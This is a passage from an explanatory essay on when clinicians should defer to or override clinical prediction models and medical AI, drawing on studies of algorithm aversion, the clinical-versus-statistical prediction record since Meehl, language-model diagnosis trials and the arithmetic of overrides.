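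One woman needed repeated transfusions because her bowel tumour bled continuously. Her anaemia, other illnesses and limited physical function put her in group D, and many of the team questioned whether to operate. Then a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the others changed their minds, because removing the tumour might stop the bleeding and improve her quality of life and chance of survival.

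Bräuner and colleagues explain that the model treated her anaemia and poor function as separate risk factors, while the team saw that the tumour had probably caused both. This resembles a broken-leg case, except that the anaemia was already in the data. The team needed to know how she would fare without an operation, and even an accurate prediction of death after surgery doesn't provide that. The surgeon's causal explanation made surgery look better for her than for other patients with the same score.

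Several participants feared that such patients would lose the chance of surgery. One predicted "surgical undertreatment because people will worry too much", and another doubted that teams would keep questioning a model they used every day. The participants wanted to remain free to disagree with it.

All those interviewed considered greater consistency the tool's main advantage, because decisions would depend less on which surgeon was attending. They did not fear standardised treatment as such. One complained of colleagues who feel sorry for a patient because he has a holiday home in Provence. The house may affect what he wants from treatment, but it has little effect on his chances of surviving an operation.

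The decisions show why consistency appealed to them. For one high-risk patient, the four teams proposed four different plans: bowel surgery if the patient was fit enough, palliative care, a choice between the two, and radiotherapy. The teams had different kinds of decision support, which may explain part of the variation. Still, a plan that seems to fit the individual patient may depend more on the team's habits than on the patient.

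In the decisions Bräuner and colleagues list, the team's risk group matched the model's in 77 of 96 assessments. Teams chose group A for every patient the model had put there, but they chose a lower group in 9 of 32 assessments of patients it had put in group D. The study did not test whether the teams' or the model's groupings were right. Only 12 clinicians, ten of them surgeons, took part in the interviews, and they were probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues were.

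### What patients want

Patients also differ in what they want from treatment. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this point in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. To rank treatments, someone must decide what counts as better. Treatments can be ranked by survival, but a patient might care more about avoiding pain or staying out of hospital than about living longer.

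For example, one treatment might offer about 14 months of life with frequent hospital stays, and another about 11 months, mostly at home. Two patients could accept both forecasts and still choose differently. McDougall worries that if a program has a fixed, hidden preference for longer life, doctors and patients could treat its ranking of treatments as a medical fact. This would revive the old paternalism in which the doctor knew best. She does not reject such programs, but wants developers to make them "value-flexible", so that the patient's own goals help determine the ranking.

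The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had confused advice with decision-making, and that machine learning could make care more personal. A patient can reject the top-ranked treatment, but she can do so for a good reason only if she or her doctor realises what the ranking measures. Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in AID-SURG, which predicts death within a year and leaves out quality of life.

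The problem is harder when patients cannot say what they want. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German anaesthetists and internists about an imagined program that would predict such a patient's wishes from medical and personal data. The most common worry, which 146 raised, was that the program would dehumanise the decision. One feared it would show only "the peak of the Gaussian distribution", meaning the most typical patients. Another wrote that "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate".

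A third doctor warned of discrimination against people with disabilities. Many healthy people cannot imagine living with a severe disability, but people who have one often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A program trained on the preferences of healthy people could therefore wrongly predict that a patient with a disability would refuse treatment.

But doctors and relatives can make the same mistake. Benzinger and colleagues cite evidence that relatives often predict patients' wishes wrongly, and 88 of the doctors thought the program could make decisions more objective or less biased. Such a program might well guess better than a distressed relative. Nobody has to guess the wishes of patients who can speak for themselves, but these patients may still need help deciding. A cancer doctor in the Belgian study said patients choosing between "two equally valid options"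 can feel completely lost.

### Uniqueness neglect

Patients also make the argument from individuality, which psychologists have studied. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's unique characteristics and circumstances. Their participants were consumers considering medical care, so the results are not direct evidence about clinicians.

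In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. The first was always human, and the second was either another human or a computer. The second was as accurate as the first, slightly more accurate or much more accurate (for surgery, participants compared complication rates instead). Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers meant a preference for the second provider. They favoured the second provider less when it was a computer than when it was an equally good human.

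Other experiments examined why people resisted AI. Those who considered themselves more unique resisted it more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI care as personalised, when participants chose for somebody else, or when AI only supported a human's decision.

Clinicians choose for other people, and decision support leaves the decision to a human, so the experiments give little reason to think that uniqueness neglect explains clinicians' resistance. They also suggest that the concern depends partly on how people see themselves, because a stranger's circumstances are as unique as their own.

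In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected to the conclusion that people had resisted AI even when it was better. They calculated the lower 95% confidence limits for the published average ratings of the more accurate computer, assuming groups of equal size.

| Service | Computer slightly better: average (lower limit) | Computer much better: average (lower limit) |
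|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

Every average and every lower limit is above 4, so participants preferred the better computer to the worse human, although they would have preferred an equally good human.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed that people prefer a human when all else is equal and weigh this preference against accuracy and price, not that people always reject AI. They pointed to another of their experiments, in which participants chose among providers that were 81%, 84% or 87% accurate and cost $20 to $60. Whether the provider was human mattered most on average, with accuracy close behind. The two sides thus agree that a large enough advantage in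 accuracy can outweigh the preference for a human. *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don’t Patients Trust It?*, a popular article by the research team published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, nonetheless reports that patients preferred a human even at a greater risk of misdiagnosis or surgical complications, a claim the ratings do not support.

In a second commentary, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) noted that people who feel unique may not believe that a reported accuracy rate applies to them. Someone who hears that a model is right for 90% of patients can answer that those patients were different. Better average results will not persuade such a person, who needs evidence about patients with the features they believe set them apart.

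Later studies give mixed support. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* (Frank, Elbæk and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people in Denmark and France early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Fewer than one in ten chose AI over a human doctor for a diagnosis. But respondents were almost as worried that the doctor would overlook what was unique about their condition as that the AI would. Worry about AI overlooking it did not significantly predict their choice, while those who worried that doctors would overlook it were more likely to choose AI. The analysis adjusted for trust in AI, which may have hidden part of the effect of worry about AI if people distrust AI because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them.

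*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tested the arrangement closest to decision support. In two experiments, 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined visiting an eye doctor. In the first, their average concern about uniqueness neglect was 3.24 out of 7 when AI suggested a diagnosis to the doctor, and 2.93 when it only highlighted features of the images. This small difference was no longer significant when the analysis included people who had misunderstood what the AI did. In the second experiment, a suggested diagnosis raised concern when the doctor looked at it together with the images, but not when the doctor had made an independent assessment first.

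Human control may therefore reduce the concern but may not always remove it. Patients may also think less of a doctor who uses AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the doctors' descriptions mentioned any use of AI, even for administration.

Larger reviews suggest that the type of task matters. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI that varied considerably with context. MIT Sloan describes another analysis that covered more than 160 studies inside and outside medicine. Its co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment.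 Most people would probably say their own medical care needs to be personal.

### Clinicians also learn from other patients

Critics of this argument reply that clinicians also reason from past patients. A urologist who thinks that a man's age or family history makes him different has learned from other patients, through training, research and memory, that these things matter. One doctor in the Belgian study spoke of a "personal algorithm" shaped by experience. Such an algorithm draws on far fewer patients than a large model does, and the doctor remembers some of them much better than others. A model may also use more details about the individual than anyone can weigh consistently at the bedside, as Duke's early warning score does.

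The reference class problem is not a reason to prefer the clinician, because clinicians must also decide which earlier patients resemble the one in front of them, usually with fewer cases and without stating which similarities they used. If the model omits an important characteristic, the clinician can object that this fact is missing.

The reply also defeats the bare claim that a patient might not respond like the average, since the clinician cannot see the individual effect either. It fails if the clinician has a specific reason to expect a different effect. The surgeon in the simulation had such a reason, because the operation might remove a cause of the patient's high risk. A patient's record can also provide one, for example if a drug has failed her twice and the model does not take this into account.

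Broken-leg cases also remain a valid reason to override the model. The pharmacist who discovers the tenfold overdose knows its dangers from what happened to other people, but also knows a fact about this patient that the model does not include. Meehl's warning still applies, so the fact should be one that a colleague could check and that would clearly change the prediction.

Differences in what patients want are unaffected, because the reply concerns only who makes the better prediction.

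## The argument for following the model

Psychologists and sociologists have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have rarely done worse. This record is the main support for the view that clinicians should defer to a good model.

Suppose clinicians misjudge 25 of every 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, a model misjudges 20, and the two disagree about 15 patients. The model's advantage must come entirely from those 15, because both are right or both are wrong about everyone else. The model is right about ten of the 15 and the clinicians are right about five. Clinicians who always follow their own view therefore save five patients from the model's errors but expose ten to their own. A clinician's sense of having exercised judgement does nothing to make up for the harm to those ten. Clinicians can improve on the model only if they can tell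 which disagreements are the five where it is wrong.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005) that experts facing high-stakes decisions should sometimes rely on a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to use, and then "submit to the child's will". Schwab (2006) makes a similar argument in *Improving Clinical Decision Making by Excising the Physician's Judgment*, published in the American Medical Association's ethics journal.

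The argument applies only where someone has shown that the model is more accurate at the task, and it leaves room for broken-leg cases.

### The record since the 1920s

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace this comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of crime, favoured each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

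In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades from an interview, personality and aptitude tests, and an eight-page personal record. A formula used only school grades and one test score, both of which the counsellors also had. It was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

An early medical comparison involved 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to receive electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff predicted each patient's outcome at a conference, while a scale added up 30 ratings from the patient's history and examination. The figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce imply that the scale put about 81% of patients in the correct outcome category out of five, compared with about 45% for the staff. Many of the ratings were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form every day, so the scale's advantage came from how it combined them.

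Meehl's 1954 book collected the comparisons then available, and he updated the count with Dawes and Faust in 1989. Grove, Zald and colleagues published a statistical review, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, in 2000. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, by Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues in 2006, concentrated on mental health and counselling.

| Review | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
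| Meehl (1954) | About 20 | Formula equal or better in every study |
| Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) | Nearly 100 | Formula equal or better in virtually every study |
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | Formula about 10% more accurate on average |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 67 | Formula 13% more accurate in the most stringent comparisons |

Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly better in 64 of the 136 studies, clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Under other ways of analysing the same studies, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of them and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the 2006 review, the gap between the formula and clinicians varied with the kind of prediction. Palo Alto University gives it as 17% for violent or criminal behaviour.

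Formulas and clinicians performed about equally well in almost half of the studies, so these results do not mean that formulas usually beat clinicians by a wide margin. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because a formula costs less to use, which is a sensible rule for an institution choosing a method. But a tie does not support the claim that refusing the formula harms patients.

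In most of the 136 studies, clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Experience and training made little difference to how clinicians compared with the formula. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though many of them would expect to learn most from it. Grove and Meehl found no field in which clinicians reliably did better than the formula, and they think many who ignore this evidence are acting unethically.

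### Why formulas do well

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a clinician who is tired, or who has just lost a patient with similar symptoms, may not. This inconsistency alone can make clinicians' judgments less accurate.

A hospital gives each of 400 patients between 3 and 6 risk points, and a formula predicts deterioration for those with 5 or more. A clinician uses the same facts and the same cut-off, but she mistakenly gives two points too many to a random quarter of the patients at each score and two points too few to another random quarter.

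| Risk points | Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Correct predictions by formula | Correct predictions by clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 65 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 280 (70%) | 240 (60%) |

The clinician knows everything in the formula, and her estimates are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic, but she is still ten percentage points less accurate than the formula. Knowing more about risk factors would not help her, because her errors come from applying what she knows inconsistently.

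Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does. The formula keeps the expert's general policy and drops the day-to-day variation. Dawes also found that even formulas that gave every input equal weight outperformed experts, provided that someone had chosen sensible inputs.

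In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then fatal. They coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the coded features did predict survival. The doctors' observations were valuable, as the information claim holds, but the doctors did not combine them in a way that predicted survival.

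Developers can also set a formula's weights by checking them against what happened to hundreds or thousands of patients, feedback that clinicians often lack. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* notes that clinicians' estimates of how long palliative cancer patients will live are mostly inaccurate and too optimistic. A model fitted to actual survival times would correct this general optimism, but it would also reproduce any errors in the records, its only source of information.

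### Algorithm aversion

If formulas do so well, people's reluctance to use them needs explaining. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested one explanation, that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. In their example, a driver shrugs off a bad detour he chose himself but may stop trusting his satnav if it suggested the detour.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and were asked to predict how well real applicants had done, using test scores, work experience and similar facts. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first went through 15 applicants and saw how accurate the model was, others saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's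 would decide their bonus, which was a dollar for each close prediction on ten more applicants.

Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it outperform them. The other studies gave the same general result, including one in which participants chose between the model and a stranger. The model outperformed the humans in all five studies, so participants who rejected it gave up money.

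None of the five studies recruited clinicians, but the same conditions may exist on hospital wards. When most alerts are false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, a nurse sees even a useful model err several times for each success. To judge the model fairly, she would also have to count the errors that she and her colleagues make without it, which no screen displays.

Losing confidence in an algorithm after it makes an error can also be reasonable. Staff who stopped responding to the Epic sepsis alerts had correctly learned that the model was weak. Rejecting an algorithm counts as aversion only when the algorithm is better than the alternative.

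Dietvorst and colleagues later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. This suggests that some people refuse algorithms because they want some control over the decision. A hospital could give clinicians that control with little loss of accuracy by limiting how far they may adjust the model's forecasts.

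*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites work by Logg and colleagues (2019) on "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. But professional forecasters in that work discounted the advice and were less accurate as a result. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people were more averse to algorithms for tasks they regarded as subjective. Since many clinicians see complex decisions as matters of insight, they may be most reluctant to take an algorithm's advice on the decisions they find hardest.

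### Aversion among clinicians

Two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* suggest that caution is part of the explanation. Participants took longer over advice from AI than over advice from a person, and in one experiment they agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. The researchers modelled each decision as evidence building up to a threshold. Participants needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting AI advice, as people do when told to avoid mistakes.

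Studies of medical images have found more resistance among senior clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust the AI. One possible cause given in the study is algorithm aversion. But the experienced examiners were also more confident than the others whether or not the AI was right, so their reluctance may have come from confidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI.

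*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows a similar difference. When the AI's diagnosis from an image differed from the clinician's, professors of ear medicine accepted the AI's in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. Across all ranks, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis reached the correct one in only 33 of 104 cases. This seems to count against refusal, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71 cases.

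Other experiments show clinicians following AI when they should not. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. Both groups of patients responded equally well. Like Dietvorst's participants, the physicians had watched an algorithm err, but they struggled to recognise the error from what they saw.

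In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some clinicians saw a list of plans that an AI suggested they consider. When the list was good, 57% of their choices were on it, compared with 30% for clinicians without AI. When the list was poor, the figures were 18% and 2%. Clinicians with a general aversion to algorithms would be unlikely to shift towards an AI's bad advice.

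No single attitude to algorithms therefore explains clinicians' refusals. Supporters of deference can fairly say that some refusals are errors of the kind Dietvorst and colleagues describe. To show that a particular refusal was such an error, they need evidence that the model was better at that task.

### Language models and physicians

Each of Meehl's formulas made one narrow kind of prediction, but language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and respond in ordinary prose, can suggest diagnoses and treatment plans for almost any case. Since 2025, researchers have compared them with physicians on problems much harder than the predictions a parole board makes.

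*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, reported the largest gap between model and physicians. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the participant starts with a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and then names a diagnosis. The researchers' system, built around a language model, was right in 80% of cases, or 85.5% with no limit on cost. Twenty-one American and British physicians averaged 20% on a subset of the cases. However, the physicians were generalists facing rare diseases, and they could not search the internet or ask a colleague, as any doctor would with such a patient.

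The differences are smaller for management, meaning the choice of tests and treatments. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 physicians on five written cases. Physicians who used GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The best model gave safer recommendations than generalist physicians. In 22% of cases, the worst model made recommendations that could have caused severe harm, most often by leaving out something the patient needed.

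Whether language models outperform doctors therefore depends on the model, the doctors and the task, so the general claim that they do is too broad to guide a hospital. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with stronger ones, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do on written cases.

### Written cases and live patients

A written case is easier for a model than a live patient because someone has already decided which facts matter, put them in order and left out most of the irrelevant ones. The case also usually has a definite answer. A live patient may forget a symptom, play down his drinking or turn out to have nothing wrong with him.

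In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. The actors consulted either Google's AMIE system or one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But text chat suits a language model better than it suits a doctor who normally sees and examines patients.

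In a 2025 revision of *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians on the records of fewer than 80 real emergency patients in Boston. From the notes available at triage, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases, and the physicians did so in about half. Neither the model nor the physicians met the patients, and both relied on what a nurse had noticed and written down.

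The gap between AMIE and doctors largely disappeared when the doctors saw the patients themselves. In *A Prospective Clinical Feasibility Study of a Conversational Diagnostic AI in an Ambulatory Primary Care Clinic* (2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment. Reviewers who did not know whether AMIE or a doctor had produced the diagnoses and plans rated them as similar in overall quality, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Patients could discuss AMIE's suggestions with the doctor, so the doctors' diagnoses and plans were not fully independent of AMIE's.

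Older kinds of model also perform about as well as clinicians in some studies of real patients. In *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke*, 18 doctors predicted how 931 stroke patients would be doing six months later. They identified 44% of those who died or remained dependent on others, with few false alarms (a specificity of 96%). At the same specificity, the statistical models identified 38% to 45%.

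*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* tested how well clinicians and a machine-learning model predicted which patients in treatment for self-injury would stop harming themselves. The model was right for 67% of patients and the clinicians for 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians became no more accurate as they treated more patients, and their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy. Adding their predictions to the model's did not improve it, so the study gives no evidence that clinicians had useful information the model lacked.

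For a clinician deciding whether to defer to a model, the fact that it only matches clinicians on real patients matters more than the fact that it far outperforms them on journal cases. Given equal results on real patients, the claim that her judgement is worse than the model's no longer holds, but she has no reason to think it is better.

### How far the comparisons reach

The comparisons test prediction from information already gathered. When clinicians and models worked from the same coded file, clinicians could not use anything they might have noticed in the room. In other comparisons clinicians had extra information, but it was not always the kind that matters at the bedside. Interviewing a student about hobbies, for example, is very different from seeing that a patient has turned grey since breakfast. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that clinicians process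 information better than models, but much weaker evidence against the claim that clinicians have useful information that models lack.

Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, although missing a case of meningitis is far worse than sending a healthy child for a blood test. A clinician who makes more errors than a model may still do her patients less harm if her errors are mostly less serious. A fair comparison would measure both at the same sensitivity, as the stroke study did, or weight each kind of error by its consequences.

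Even a good prediction may not justify any particular action. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* combined results from 102 models and found that the odds of suicide were 7.7 times as high in patients the models classed as high-risk as in the rest. Despite this strong association, only 2.8% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, because suicide is rare. The models also missed more than half of the patients who died by suicide. Admitting everyone in the high-risk group would mean confining about 35 people for each one who would otherwise have died, and the prediction doesn't show that admission would prevent that death. Supporters of deferring to models on treatment need evidence that patients do better when clinicians follow the models' recommendations.

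Finally, a model that is more accurate than clinicians overall can be less accurate for a subgroup. Suppose a model is right for 88% of 900 ordinary patients and 60% of 100 transplant patients, while clinicians are right for 80% of both. The model makes 852 correct predictions out of 1,000 and the clinicians make 800, so a hospital that looked only at the totals would tell its staff to follow the model for everyone. The transplant patients would then get 60 correct predictions instead of 80. If clinicians followed the model for the 900 ordinary patients and used their own judgment for the 100 transplant patients, the total would rise to 872.

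## Whether clinicians' overrides improve decisions

The hospital with the transplant patients knew in advance in which cases its clinicians did better than the model. On a real ward, clinicians have to identify these cases themselves, one patient at a time. Whether their overrides help depends on how often the model is wrong in the cases they pick.

### The break-even point

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a correct prediction produces an error, and overriding a wrong one corrects it. Let A be the model's accuracy across all patients, r the share of patients for whom clinicians override it, and m its accuracy on those patients. The overrides lose the predictions that the model had right, a share rm of all patients, and gain those it had wrong, a share r(1 − m). Therefore:

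accuracy with overrides = A − rm + r(1 − m) = A + r(1 − 2m)

This is higher than A only if m is below one half. Suppose a model is right for 85% of 1,000 patients and clinicians override it for 10% of them.

| | Model right in 70% of overridden cases | Model right in 30% of overridden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions lost | 70 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 70 |
| Correct decisions in total | 810 (81%) | 890 (89%) |

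The condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate, even though overall accuracy does not appear in it. A model that is right for 85% of patients is wrong for 15%, so clinicians who overrode it at random would have an m of 85% and would reduce accuracy to 78%. To break even, they have to find a group of patients for whom the model is wrong half the time, which is more than three times its usual error rate. If the model is right for 95% of patients, its error rate in that group has to be ten times the usual rate. When a hospital replaces a mediocre model with a good one, its clinicians need to become more selective about when to override.

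Many decisions have more than two options, so an override can replace one wrong answer with another. Overrides improve accuracy only if clinicians are right more often than the model on the cases they override. If the model chose the best of five treatments for 40% of these patients and clinicians did so for 30%, the overrides would do harm even though the model was usually wrong.

The formula also covers only overrides that reverse a decision. Most of the overrides in the study of blood pressure alerts only postponed it.

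### When one error is worse than the other

The formula weights every error equally. Suppose that missing a case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A model clears 100 patients, but an uneasy clinician tests them all and finds that 20 are ill. The model was right about the other 80, so by the formula these were bad overrides. But the clinician has prevented 20 missed cases, which would have done as much harm as 180 false alarms, and has caused 80 false alarms.

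For overrides to improve decisions, clinicians must be right much more often when they dismiss an alarm than when they test a patient the model didn't flag. If the model flags 100 patients and the clinician sends them all home, missing 20 cases would outweigh avoiding 80 unnecessary tests.

| Harm of a missed case | Raising an alarm helps if the model is right in fewer than | Dismissing an alarm helps if the model is right in fewer than |
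|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% of these cases | 50% of these cases |
| 4 times a false alarm | 80% | 20% |
| 9 times a false alarm | 90% | 10% |

A hospital that counts all overrides together could miss this difference. Its clinicians might help patients when they raise alarms but endanger them when they dismiss alarms, or the reverse.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency department

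Clinicians can pick out a model's errors only if they have information that the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one US health system with bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency physician had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, to predict whether a patient needs to be admitted. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

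The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
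| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have produced the most accurate decisions, but for every 1,000 patients it would have sent home about 113 who needed care, compared with about 4 for the physicians. It would also have avoided roughly 350 unnecessary admissions. The physicians' decisions were better if sending home a patient who needs care is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, and few people would dispute that it is. The score with its usual cut-off of 1 is a stronger alternative to the physicians' judgment, because it missed almost as few patients who needed care and admitted fewer who didn't.

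To test whether the physicians had extra information, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts, so no model limited to those facts could tell the two patients apart. If the physicians couldn't either, swapping their decisions within each pair would remove errors as often as it added them. In 1,000 pairs, a swap would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in 2. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result, so the physicians knew something relevant. They may have known whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score.

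The test supports the information claim only for comparisons with models restricted to those nine facts. A model with access to the full record might also have the information about the blood thinners. The extra information made a difference in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs.

A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), sorted the patients into seven groups within which simple models could not further separate high risk from low risk. Physicians' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding them to the predictions for all patients reduced the average error so little that the change could have been chance. The researchers then examined policies that used the physician's decision in some groups and a fixed rule in the rest. One policy used physicians' decisions only in the group where their judgement added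 most. It settled 86% of cases automatically and cut the share of unnecessary admissions among patients who did not need care from 77% to 54%. But it identified 97.4% of the patients who needed care, short of the 99% that guidelines expect.

These were disagreements between physicians and a score, not recorded overrides. They show that overriding the score could sometimes have helped, but that always trusting the physician would have lost much of the benefit.

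### Testing for heart attack

Physicians can also have more information than a model and still make worse decisions. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer examined this possibility in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) by training a model on emergency department records to predict which patients would be found to have a blocked heart artery if tested. The doctors had made their decisions without the model, so the researchers could look for cases where those decisions conflicted with its predictions and check what happened to the patients.

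Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and the tests rarely found anything that needed treatment. They also left many high-risk patients untested, who then had high rates of heart attack, other serious cardiac events and death. If the doctors had skipped these tests because they could see that the patients were well, those rates should have been low.

A doctor might still have had a good reason not to test. Some patients are too frail for the treatment that would follow, and a later heart attack would not prove that testing them would have helped. Mullainathan and Obermeyer partly addressed this objection by comparing emergency shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. Patients do not choose their shift, so the comparison is a little like a randomised trial. High-risk patients did better if they arrived during shifts that tested more, while low-risk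 patients had no detectable benefit.

The researchers attribute the errors partly to doctors' oversimplified picture of risk. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain, and too little to less striking facts in the record. This is the kind of error a clinician would bring back by overriding the model.

### Radiologists with AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how clinicians use a model's output by asking 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. Depending on the condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers treated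 the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by a modest 4%. This is further evidence for the information claim, since the AI had no access to the history.

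Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also did worse with AI if they had been confident without it that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who correctly puts the risk at 5% and then sees an AI estimate of 40% may raise their own estimate and order an unnecessary follow-up.

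Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's output with their own judgement. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which alone would only have made its help less useful. They also treated its output as independent of their judgement, although both were based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and considers pneumonia three times as likely as not, a probability of 75%. The AI's output alone also favours pneumonia by three to one. If the two judgements were independent, the odds would rise to nine to one, or 90%. But if the AI's output is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and the radiologist should stay at 75%.

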